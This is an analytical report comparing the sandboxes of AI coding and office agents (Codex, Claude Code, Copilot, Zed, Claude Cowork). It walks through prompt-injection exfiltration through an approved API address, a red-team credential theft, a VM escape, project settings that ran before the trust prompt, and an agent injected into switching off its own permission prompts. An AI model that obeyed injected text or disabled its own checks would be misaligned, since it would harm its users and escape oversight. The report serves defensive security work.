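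According to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), the harness checks the exit code and error output when a command fails. If the sandbox caused the failure, Codex can ask the developer to let the command exceed its limits. She can approve that one action or every action of the same type for the rest of the session (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). She can also pass these requests to an automatic reviewer, which sees only actions that would otherwise need her approval.

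Neither the user nor the reviewer normally checks what happens inside the sandbox. Codex can overwrite or delete the user's project files without asking, because the workspace is writable. OpenAI relies on version control to make such damage reversible. On launch, Codex checks whether the folder is under version control and recommends read-only mode if it is not. OpenAI also advises users to commit their work often, so that they can undo a bad change in small steps.

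### Opening the network

Many ordinary tasks, such as downloading a code library, need the network. The developer can approve each command that needs it or turn on network access for everything in the sandbox. If she turns it on and changes nothing else, every command gets unrestricted outbound access.

A separate proxy feature, off by default, can limit commands' network traffic to domains the user has listed. If she turns on the proxy without listing any, commands can't reach any outside destination. The proxy doesn't turn on network access, so it has no effect while that setting is off. She could easily miss that the two settings are separate and open the whole internet to install one library.

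By default, the proxy also blocks connections to the laptop itself and to private networks, where internal services often accept requests from any computer that can reach them. An attacker who controls a domain could try to get around this block by changing the address behind the domain name after Codex has checked it, a technique called DNS rebinding. Codex looks up each name before connecting and refuses those that lead to private addresses. OpenAI warns that this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises anyone who expects such attacks to add limits at a lower level of the network.

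Codex can search the web even when its commands have no network access. By default, it receives results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This reduces its exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary web pages, but an indexed page can still contain hostile text. In full access mode, Codex searches the live web by default.

### Enforcement on macOS and Linux

On macOS, Codex enforces these limits with Seatbelt, a tool built into the operating system. Codex generates a profile, a set of rules for the chosen sandbox mode, and runs each command under it. To change the limits, Codex only has to generate a different profile.

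OpenAI has changed the combination of tools it uses to sandbox Codex on Linux. According to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025), in November 2025 Codex controlled access to files with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts which files a process can use. It blocked the network with seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the kernel.

In version 0.115, Codex switched to bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the file system. OpenAI's documentation lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the default combination, although *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) also lists Landlock. Zed, a company whose code editor has its own agent, also uses bubblewrap and has described how it works. In a simple setup, bubblewrap shows the command the whole disk as read-only, then adds the folders the command may change.

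To do this, bubblewrap has to create a namespace, the Linux term for such a separate view, and some Linux distributions restrict this for security reasons. Codex warns the user at startup if it cannot find bubblewrap or its built-in substitute cannot create the namespace. OpenAI's suggested fix lifts the restriction for every program on the computer. Claude Code also relies on bubblewrap, but Anthropic suggests a narrower fix, a security profile that gives the permission to bubblewrap alone.

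Containers can block the same kernel functions. When they do, OpenAI advises users to run Codex with full access inside the container and rely on the container as the boundary. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex credentials, so OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted code.

### The redesign on Windows

Windows had no built-in tool that suited a coding agent. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that in September 2025 Windows users had two poor options: approve nearly every command, even reads, or give Codex full access. An earlier OpenAI documentation page, *Sandboxing*, described the Windows sandbox as experimental and recommended running Codex in a container or in Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Microsoft feature that runs Linux programs on Windows.

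OpenAI considered three existing Windows tools and rejected them all. One was AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox for apps. The operating system enforces its restrictions, but it is meant for programs whose needs are known in advance. A coding agent runs shells, package managers, Python and whatever else a task requires, so nobody can list its needs beforehand.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It offers stronger isolation and can run almost any software. However, the developer's project and tools would be outside it, so OpenAI would have had to set up each machine and build a connection to the real files. Windows Home also does not include Windows Sandbox.

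Mandatory Integrity Control assigns trust levels to programs and files and prevents a program from changing files with a higher level than its own. OpenAI could have given both Codex and the developer's workspace a low level. This would have limited where Codex could write, but every other low-trust program on the computer could also have written to the workspace.

#### A prototype without administrator rights

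OpenAI's engineers then built their own sandbox from more basic parts of Windows. They wanted it to work without administrator rights, partly because some developers lack those rights on their work computers.

The prototype controlled writes through security identifiers, the identities to which Windows attaches permissions. An identifier usually belongs to a user or a group, but software can create an artificial one. The prototype created one for the sandbox and gave it permission to change files in the workspace. It then ran each command with a write-restricted token, an identity record that makes Windows check every write twice. Windows first checks that the user has permission to change the file, then that at least one identifier on a short list attached to the token does too. The first check rarely blocks a write, because the developer may change almost any of her own files. The second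 generally allows writes only in the workspace, where the artificial identifier has permission.

This gave OpenAI precise control over file writes but was slower, because Windows had to change the permissions on real folders. That could take a long time in a large project, and any later change to the limits could require repeating it.

The network was harder to control because installing Windows Firewall rules generally requires administrator rights. The prototype instead changed settings that ordinary programs read. It directed web traffic to an address that didn't work, made Git's remote connections fail, and placed dummy versions of two remote-access tools where programs would find them before the real ones. A package installer would then usually fail, and Codex could ask the developer to approve the connection.

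Windows did not enforce these limits, so a program that ignored the settings and opened its own connection could reach the internet. Hostile code would do this on purpose, and Wiesen points out that plenty of well-meant software would do it because its developers had written their own networking code. This was a serious weakness in a sandbox that lets commands read nearly everything. To fix it, OpenAI gave up its aim of avoiding administrator rights.

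#### Separate users and firewall rules

Administrator rights gave OpenAI access to Windows Firewall, but the firewall could not single out the sandboxed commands because it could not match the artificial identifier. A rule for Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs, and a rule for her user account would have blocked everything else she was running, because Codex's commands ran under that account.

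OpenAI therefore moved the commands to different accounts. During setup, which needs an administrator's approval, Codex creates two local Windows users, one for offline commands and one for online commands. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from the offline user. Because the rules apply to the account, they work even if a program ignores proxy settings. Commands still carry a write-restricted token, so the limits on writing remain.

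The new accounts made the design much more complicated. A Windows user normally cannot read another user's profile folder, so even simple file reads would often have failed. Setup therefore grants the sandbox users read access to the developer's profile and to common system folders. Codex does this in the background because it can take a long time. Setup also encrypts the sandbox users' passwords and stores them where those users cannot read them.

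On Windows, Codex runs under the developer's account and could not reliably launch a restricted command as another user. It now starts a small helper program under the sandbox user's account, and the helper applies the restrictions and launches the command.

Separate accounts could have hidden many of the developer's secrets, since programs often store keys in the user's profile folder. OpenAI restored access to that folder because it wanted the sandbox to be able to read whatever the real user could. The redesign greatly strengthened the network block, but secrets could still be read from inside the sandbox.

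As of June 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed the older design, which works without administrator rights, as an option. Two Windows users who both have the sandbox on may therefore have very different network protection.

### Codex in the cloud

Codex can also run on OpenAI's servers, in a container with no access to the developer's laptop. Each task there has a setup phase and an agent phase. During setup, the container can use the network to install the libraries the project needs, and it can use any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

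Separating the setup phase from the agent phase protects particularly well against prompt injection. If the agent reads hostile instructions in a library's documentation, the configured secrets have already been removed and there is no internet connection for sending out the code. The setup phase is more exposed, because a malicious library that runs code during installation could access both the secrets and the network. Users can turn on internet access for the agent phase, either fully or only for a list of domains.

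An agent without secrets cannot do work that requires them, such as running a test against a password-protected database. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the GitHub credential in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent can still push code while it works. The proxy checks details such as whether the push goes to the configured branch, then attaches the real credential. This takes more engineering than deleting a secret, and it works only for services that the proxy supports.

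### Protected folders and administrators' limits

Codex keeps the .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only even in a writable workspace. The .git folder contains the project's history and can also contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. An agent that could edit a hook could plant code that runs later in the developer's own terminal, outside the sandbox. Codex protects .codex and .agents, when they exist, because they can hold settings and instructions for agents. Saving a commit also writes to .git, so it needs an exception. Zed does not let its agent even request write access to .git.

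The developer can loosen most of these limits on her own computer. In a company, administrators can set requirements that users cannot override. OpenAI lets its own staff use only the read-only and workspace-write modes, not full access. Its network policy allows a few expected destinations, blocks a text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Web search must use OpenAI's stored index. OpenAI also uses the Codex sandbox as one of several layers around long-running agents such as OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

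OpenAI's internal configuration is looser than the public default in some respects. It makes an employee's whole development folder writable, so a bad command in one project could damage the others. It also lets certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including some that list proposed code changes on GitHub or show the state of a group of servers. Engineers use these commands constantly, and they are meant only to read information. These exceptions probably make people less inclined to turn off the whole sandbox, but each one relies on the command doing no more than the administrator expects.

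### Defaults in other products

Claude Code and Zed also use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, so the products differ most in their default settings and in which tools the sandbox covers.

| Product | Sandbox at first use | Network for sandboxed commands | What runs outside the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex on the user's computer | On | Off | Tools from connected servers, and commands that a rule or the user exempts |
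| Claude Code | Off | Once the sandbox is on, approved domains only, with none approved at first | Built-in file tools, connected servers, hooks and exempted commands |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Off | Once the sandbox is on, open | Tools that do not run as supported processes |
| Zed | On since version 1.14 | Off | The editing tool, other companies' agents, connected servers and the ordinary terminal |

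Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, began sandboxing the agent's commands by default on macOS in October 2025, with network access off. Google's Gemini CLI, a terminal agent, shipped in 2025 with its sandbox off by default. The sandbox turned on only if the user enabled it or chose to skip the confirmation prompts.

Codex and Zed give the most protection to users who never open the settings. On Windows, though, Zed's sandbox works only through Windows Subsystem for Linux. VS Code's guide to secure development with AI warns that Copilot's sandbox can give commands access to developer-tool folders and credentials outside the workspace, including those for Git and GitHub. The guide recommends using a built-in command to see which restrictions are in force.

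Vendors promote sandboxes partly as a way to reduce interruptions. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Most of the reduction presumably came from the auto-allow setting, which runs commands without a prompt if they stay inside the sandbox.

The 84% reduction in prompts measures convenience. Anthropic did not report how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how much damage it prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. Bypass mode would remove nearly all prompts without protecting users. The figure also comes from Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from other people's, and from a time when Claude Code asked about most actions. Now that auto mode is the default, adding a sandbox removes far fewer prompts, and its main benefit is limiting what a command can do.

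### What a working sandbox leaves exposed

Even with the network blocked, a command could copy the developer's keys into a project file, which she might later publish by accident. Codex lets her block reads of particular files, or of all files whose names match a pattern, while keeping the workspace writable. To use this option, she has to know where her secrets are, and many developers have forgotten where they left old keys.

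Three prototypes of Willison's design, released in November 2026, send commands from Codex, Claude Code or another agent called Pi to a separate Linux environment. Commands there can access only the folders that the user connects, and they start with no network access. A proxy can hold the keys to any services that the user allows. The agent program stays on the laptop, so its commands cannot alter it or its immediate surroundings. Tools installed on the laptop are not automatically available in the Linux environment. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox partly because it had the same drawback.

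Tools outside the sandbox are also a risk. Codex always asks for approval before calling a connected tool that is labelled as destructive, so this check depends on the tool's author having labelled it correctly. Users can reduce the risk from tool servers on their own computer by starting them with a Codex command that runs other programs in its sandbox, a use that Bolin gives as an example. But if a tool acts through an online service, such as an email account, the local sandbox cannot limit what the service does with the request.

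Files an agent writes inside the sandbox can also cause harm outside it. Zed gives the example of an agent that adds malicious code to a file that runs whenever someone builds the project. The code can do little inside the sandbox, but if the user then builds the project in an ordinary terminal, it runs with all of the user's access. A sandbox cannot prevent this if it lets the agent write useful code, so someone still has to review the code before running it outside the sandbox.

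Users also let some commands run outside the sandbox. Docker, a container program, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need it have to run its commands outside. When the sandbox blocks another command, Claude may ask to retry it without the sandbox. Anthropic lets users and administrators turn off these retries, which is safer but leaves some tasks unfinished.

Even a sensible exception may give an agent access to something the user didn't mean to approve. Zed describes an attack in which the user approves access to a folder, and the agent replaces that folder with a link to a more sensitive one before the command starts. The window for this swap usually lasts only a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can try many times. Zed's sandbox detects the change and refuses to run the command.

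### Policy files that fail silently

Companies usually distribute their restrictions in a settings file, and a mistake in that file can silently remove the protection. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for the settings that companies use to control Copilot. GitHub explained that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", according to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective. For example, an administrator might forbid agents to read a folder of customer data but misplace a comma in the file, and the agents could then start normally without the restriction.

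A validator can find a syntax error, but it cannot confirm that a session has loaded the policy or that the operating system is enforcing it. Convective recommends starting a new session after each change and checking which rules it has loaded. The administrator should then have the agent try to read a forbidden folder, contact a blocked domain and use a credential it should not have. All three attempts should fail with an error. Convective suggests running these tests from a script after every change, because a software update can also stop a working rule from applying. Codex's command for running programs in its sandbox can help with these tests, and on macOS it can also record what the sandbox refused.

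Products also differ in what they do when they cannot start the sandbox. Claude Code shows a warning and continues without one. The desktop Copilot app, which gained a local sandbox on 23 September, stops with an error. An error is more annoying than a warning but harder to overlook.

A correct policy may also apply in fewer places than the administrator assumes. The Copilot app's sandbox does not apply to sessions in the cloud or on remote computers. In VS Code, users can run Claude and Codex as agents, but neither can enforce the controls a company has set for Copilot, so VS Code disables both where those controls apply. An administrator can make an exception, but the agents then run without Copilot's restrictions and need their own limits.

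## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine and a list of approved addresses

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work such as sorting files, building spreadsheets and drafting reports. Anthropic released it in its Mac app on 12 January 2026. Willison noted that day that Anthropic described it as "Claude Code for the rest of your work". Cowork is built on Claude Code, but Anthropic isolated it much more strongly. Until July, Cowork used a virtual machine on the user's own computer to run the code it wrote.

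The virtual machine was meant to restrict that code to the folders the user had chosen. Within two days of the launch, a security company showed that files in those folders could still leak through an internet address that Cowork needed to work.

### Users who cannot judge a command

Claude Code originally relied on permission prompts because most of its users were developers, who could read a shell command and judge the risk. Many of Cowork's users can't do this. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder, which a developer can check in seconds but most office workers would not understand.

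Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, describes the same problem in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*. In his example, if Claude is working for a lawyer and asks to install Homebrew, a program that installs other programs, the lawyer can only guess whether to agree. Rieseberg also doubts that people who can understand scripts would keep reading them once the agent had become part of their routine. Anthropic concluded that if typical users can't judge exceptions to the boundary, it should always be on and they shouldn't be asked to approve any.

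The virtual machine also makes Claude more capable. Many office laptops don't have Python, and some employers don't let staff install anything. Inside the virtual machine, Claude can install whatever it needs without changing the laptop. Rieseberg argues that this helps IT departments, because the virtual machine's file and network limits apply to anything Claude installs there.

Cowork still asks for permission before permanently deleting files, even in the mode that skips all other approvals, according to Anthropic's user guide *Use Claude Cowork safely*. The lawyer can answer that request sensibly because it concerns her own documents.

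### A container on a server and a virtual machine on a laptop

Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, also writes code and runs it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code cannot access the user's computer, so a mistake can do the user little harm. Anthropic was more concerned with protecting its own servers and isolating customers from each other. Most of the security work before launch was therefore conventional, such as configuring the network and authenticating internal services to each other.

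That container cannot open the user's folders and keeps no workspace between sessions, so it would not have suited Cowork. Anthropic instead put a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. The virtual machine runs on Apple's virtualisation software on a Mac, and on Windows it uses the same Microsoft system as the current Windows Subsystem for Linux.

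If the lawyer chooses a folder of contracts, Cowork mounts that folder and one called .claude, making both available inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's description of this design, nothing else on the laptop was visible from inside.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Read-only access is enough for summarising contracts. The no-delete mode would keep Claude from removing a contract, but Claude could still ruin one with a bad edit. A link inside a folder can lead somewhere else on the laptop, so Anthropic advises developers to work out where a link leads before checking whether the location is allowed. Company administrators can restrict which folders their staff may connect.

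The user's credentials stay in the laptop's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords, and never enter the virtual machine. The virtual machine receives a token that is valid for one session and grants fewer permissions than the user's login. If the token leaks, it can be revoked without affecting that login.

The limits inside the machine are much looser. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms. Two are enforced outside the machine's kernel and would still work if the agent gained full control inside. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal. Pluto Security, which examined the machine's disk image and logs, found a background program running with full administrator rights and no firewall rules. It concluded that the outer boundary provided nearly all the protection. This design is reasonable as long as the outer boundary exposes only what the user chose.

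### Moving the agent loop outside

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could exempt a command from running there. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. An injected instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

With this design, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the laptop and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still talk to the user, help find the fault and work with files, but shell commands return an error.

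Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that give Claude extra tools, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to work with other programs on the laptop, such as a database.

Anthropic reports that moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that Claude's code can use. This is less true of Claude's file tools and web requests, which now run directly on the laptop, where a permission system in the app limits them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. A bug in that system could expose files that the virtual machine used to keep out of reach.

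Local tool servers have even fewer limits, since they run with the same permissions as any other program the user installs. Companies can turn them off, but a lawyer working alone has to decide whether to trust a plugin that includes one. This is much like the decision about Homebrew that the virtual machine was meant to spare her.

### Files that left through an approved address

By default, Cowork's virtual machine could send traffic only to addresses on an allowlist. The list had to include the address of Anthropic's API, which programs use to reach its models and other services, because Cowork cannot function without it. The same address accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer.

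*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the resulting leak on 14 January. PromptArmor, an AI security company, had given Cowork a document containing hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the user's folder to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The sandbox worked as specified, and its proxy let the upload through because the destination was Anthropic's own address.

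PromptArmor demonstrated the leak on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and then on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). Once Cowork had access to the folder, the user did not have to approve anything.

The weakness had also been known for three months. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. At Cowork's launch, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and watch for suspicious actions. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports PromptArmor's objection that non-technical users could not be expected to recognise such actions. The objection is strong, because Anthropic had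 chosen a virtual machine on the grounds that these users could not judge technical actions. Anthropic then promised to update the virtual machine. Its current guide says users shouldn't expect to check every command but should still watch for signs of prompt injection.

#### What an allowlist permits

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. After the leak, it concluded that each entry is better understood as granting capabilities, because approving an address allows every function available there. Anthropic had approved its API's address so that Cowork could use the model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

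The same applies to other companies' services, such as a file-sharing site that the lawyer's firm approves only for downloads. Before approving an address, an administrator therefore needs to know what people can do there and whose accounts they can use.

#### Tying requests to the session

Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects any request made with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content for the sender. Cowork can still reach the model, but injected instructions can no longer make it send files to someone else's account through the API.

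Anthropic could not easily have made this check on its servers. An upload made with the attacker's key looks the same there as any other upload by that customer, and only inside the virtual machine is it clear that the request came from a Cowork session. But a proxy inside the machine is more exposed, because code that took full control of the machine might be able to tamper with it.

The repair works because Anthropic both issues the token and runs the service. To do the same for a file-sharing site, the proxy would have to be programmed to recognize how that site identifies its accounts. Every other address on the list therefore needs its own check, or the user has to accept that data could leave through it.

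Anthropic warns that Cowork's network settings, including the list of approved addresses, do not cover web search, the page-fetching tool, or connected services, including the browser extension. The page-fetching tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. An administrator who blocks all network access for code may still need to turn off web search and the browser extension.

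### An employee who supplied the attacker's instructions

The attacker's instructions came from a file in the Cowork leak, but from the user in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with Claude Code. A member of Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tricked an employee into running a prompt containing them. Claude Code sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

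The high rate shows that the theft was repeatable, but all 25 runs used the same prompt, so they provide little evidence of how often other prompts would work. The runs also did not test how many employees would fall for such an email.

Because the user had entered the instructions, there was no departure from the user's wishes for Anthropic's model defences to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too. But a careful contractor might have asked why a setup task required sending credentials to a stranger.

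A model can also apply a rule that doesn't depend on the user's wishes, such as the automatic reviewer's hard block on sending out secrets. That rule might well have stopped some of the 24 thefts, but given the reviewer's error rates, there was no guarantee it would have stopped them all.

Either a file boundary around the credentials or a network limit on the upload would have kept the credentials from being uploaded. Cowork's original design provided the file boundary, because the credentials would have been outside the virtual machine unless the employee had connected the folder containing them. With its default settings, Claude Code's sandbox provides only the network limit, and only for shell commands.

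The file boundary is safer than the network limit if the attacker can use an approved address. The network limit would have failed, as Cowork's allowlist did, if the prompt had directed the credentials to an attacker's account on a permitted service.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack and might have picked up the instructions. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that it would notice if any did.

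### What company security software could not see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why EDR couldn't inspect the virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude's code also blocked the security software. EDR could detect that a virtual machine was running, but not what the programs in it were doing.

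This matters most to companies that must monitor their computers by law or contract. If a document containing malicious instructions led Claude to gather a law firm's contracts from inside the virtual machine, the firm's EDR software would not raise an alert.

Anthropic partly addressed this by letting administrators export event logs, though it acknowledged that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of what their staff do with Claude. By October, the Compliance API included Cowork activity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. EDR still cannot inspect the virtual machine, so companies depend on Anthropic's records of what the agent did.

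### From the laptop to Anthropic's servers

Cowork no longer uses a local virtual machine for most new work. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile to handle the office work* (2026) dates the change to 7 July, when Anthropic brought Cowork to phones and the web and began running tasks in the cloud by default. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026), Rieseberg said Anthropic made the change because users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and because their work stopped when they closed the laptop. The virtual machine that Pluto Security examined had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image, a heavy load for an ordinary office laptop.

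Since 6 October, new tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run in the cloud, while older ones continue on the user's computer. Existing desktop users in companies can still run Cowork locally. In September, *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on a version that merges Cowork with ordinary chat. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* confirms that this version has no local option.

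| Product and design | Where the agent loop runs | Where code runs | Access to files on the user's computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | A temporary gVisor container on those servers | None |
| Cowork, original design | Inside the local virtual machine | The same virtual machine | Folders mounted in the machine |
| Cowork, later local design | Directly on the user's computer | The local virtual machine | Connected folders, with permission checks by the app |
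| Cowork in the cloud | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | The same sandbox | Connected folders, through the desktop app while it is open |

Each cloud session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox cannot reach the user's home or company network, and its session tokens expire within hours. Tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox. All its traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so code that took over the sandbox could not change the proxy. For Enterprise customers, network access is off by default.

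Moving the work to the cloud separates Claude's code further from the laptop, but Anthropic's servers then process any local file that Claude opens. A firm that must keep some of its work on its own computers may find this unacceptable. EDR on the laptop cannot monitor cloud sessions either.

The sandbox also restricts only the code Claude runs. Anthropic's guide warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" through the access it has been given. If the lawyer connects her email, Claude can read a hostile message and send a reply in either kind of session. When Claude operates her screen directly, no sandbox separates it from her apps.

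### Which components failed

In its May account, Anthropic concludes that the standard components (the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp) held, while the parts it had built itself failed, and it identifies the allowlist proxy as the one that broke. It explains that attackers have tested widely used components for years, whereas a new proxy has had little scrutiny. It therefore advises developers to be wary of anything custom-built.

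A flaw published in June supports this view. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that Cowork on the Mac started its virtual machine without properly checking that the disk image was unaltered. Someone who could already run code on the Mac could have changed the image. The fault was in Anthropic's own start-up code, and a later version fixed it.

Armadin, another security company, reported flaws in the isolation and network limits of Cowork on Windows. Anthropic replied that these did not qualify as a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). This objection has some merit, since malicious code on a laptop can usually read the user's files without Cowork, but it is less convincing for a company that relies on the network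 limits to contain the agent.

In July, two months after Anthropic published its conclusion, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Cowork could break out of its virtual machine and read files across the whole Mac, including credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that they combined a flaw in the Linux kernel with a writable mount that exposed the Mac's entire file system. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been running Cowork this way. *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that some were still vulnerable on 27 July.

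The Linux kernel is a standard component, so Anthropic's conclusion is too simple. But the kernel flaw gave the researchers control of only the virtual machine. They reached the rest of the Mac through the mount, without needing to break the hypervisor. If the mount had contained only the folders the user had chosen, as Anthropic's description of the original design implied, full control of the virtual machine would have exposed little beyond those folders.

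The hypervisor's record therefore supports Anthropic's advice to use established components, but the advice doesn't cover how developers should configure them. A vendor that ships a virtual machine also has to keep its kernel patched on every user's computer. Cloud sessions remove both the local kernel and the mount. Access to files on the laptop then depends on permission checks in the desktop app, which Anthropic also built itself.

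## Coding agents whose settings a project or the agent could change

Coding agents read their permission rules, sandbox options and lists of tool servers from text files. Some of these files are in the project folder, so that everyone on a team gets the same settings. Anyone who can change the project can therefore try to change the limits on the agent.

A permission file cannot reliably restrain an agent that can edit it. Suppose the developer with the failing test has told her agent to ask before it runs shell commands. If the agent can edit the file that holds this rule, a prompt injection can make it delete the rule and then run a command. The harness will not ask for her approval, because it is correctly enforcing the altered file.

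A project's settings file can also take effect too early. Coding agents commonly ask the user whether she trusts an unfamiliar project before they start work in it. If the harness has already applied the project's settings by then, it has followed a stranger's instructions without her consent, and she can't prevent that by refusing.

Between June and October 2025, researchers reported six such flaws in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor. The vendors patched each one within about two months. Similar flaws turned up in Claude Code in 2026 because it still took settings from the projects it opened.

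### Claude Code and the trust prompt

Project settings in Claude Code can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. The settings can also list tool servers to launch and change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe how they found a flaw in each of these functions.

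The flaw in hooks came from an unclear trust prompt. Claude Code asked users whether they trusted the files in a new folder, and the wording suggested that it would run files only with their permission. Once a user accepted, the project's hooks ran without further permission. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Before the fix, users could have protected themselves by reading the settings file first or refusing to trust the project. Version 1.0.87 reworded the warning, but hooks still ran once a user accepted, so the fix helped only people who read the new text.

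Claude Code now explicitly warned users that a project's tool servers could run commands. However, a project's settings could approve its own tool servers in advance, and Claude Code then started them before the user had answered the trust prompt. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 8.7. From version 1.0.111, Claude Code waited for the user's approval before starting the servers, regardless of the project's settings.

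The third flaw exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic. A project could redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, and Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user could answer the trust prompt. Version 2.0.65 sends no requests until the user accepts the prompt.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* rates the key leak at only 5.3. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that it could do more damage than the other two, because developers in a team may share a workspace on Anthropic's platform. They showed that one stolen key gave access to files other members had uploaded there. The score includes no effect beyond the vulnerable system, so it probably understates the risk to such a team.

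In response to the early-execution reports it received between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic says Claude Code now waits until the user accepts the trust prompt before it parses or runs the project's configuration. Parsing has to wait too, because the harness can act on a value as soon as it reads it. In Anthropic's main example, a hook ran before the trust prompt appeared, whereas the hook in Check Point's test ran only after the researchers had accepted the prompt. Anthropic doesn't identify the reports, so its example may not refer to Check Point's.

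Before the patches, a careful user could inspect a project's configuration folders in a plain text viewer before starting Claude Code. Donenfeld and Vanunu still recommend this, but it depends on the user recognising a dangerous setting and repeating the check after every update. The researchers warn that an attacker could hide such a setting in an otherwise useful pull request, and that reviewers tend to treat configuration as harmless.

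She could also have opened unfamiliar projects in a container without her other credentials, which would have limited what a hostile hook or tool server could reach. It would not have protected the API key, which Claude Code needed inside the container, unless a proxy held the key or an allowlist blocked the attacker's address. The patches for the second and third flaws removed the early execution and early requests, which she could not have prevented by answering the prompt differently.

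### GitHub Copilot and its own permission prompts

Copilot's agent could switch off its own permission prompts. Johann Rehberger, who later reported the Cowork upload weakness, describes the flaw in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The agent could edit project files without approval, and one of those files could hold a setting that disabled every confirmation. Hostile text in a source file or web page could therefore lead the agent to change the setting and run commands without asking the user. Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk found the flaw independently.

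VS Code showed the agent's edits for review, but GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the agent had already saved them, so choosing to keep an edit had no effect. Undoing an edit might come too late, because the editor reloads some settings as soon as the file changes. A GitHub researcher found that the agent could also edit the user's personal settings, outside the project, and so change the command that started a tool server.

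Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August security updates. *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 and lists Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12 as affected. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate program for which the entry gives no fixed version.

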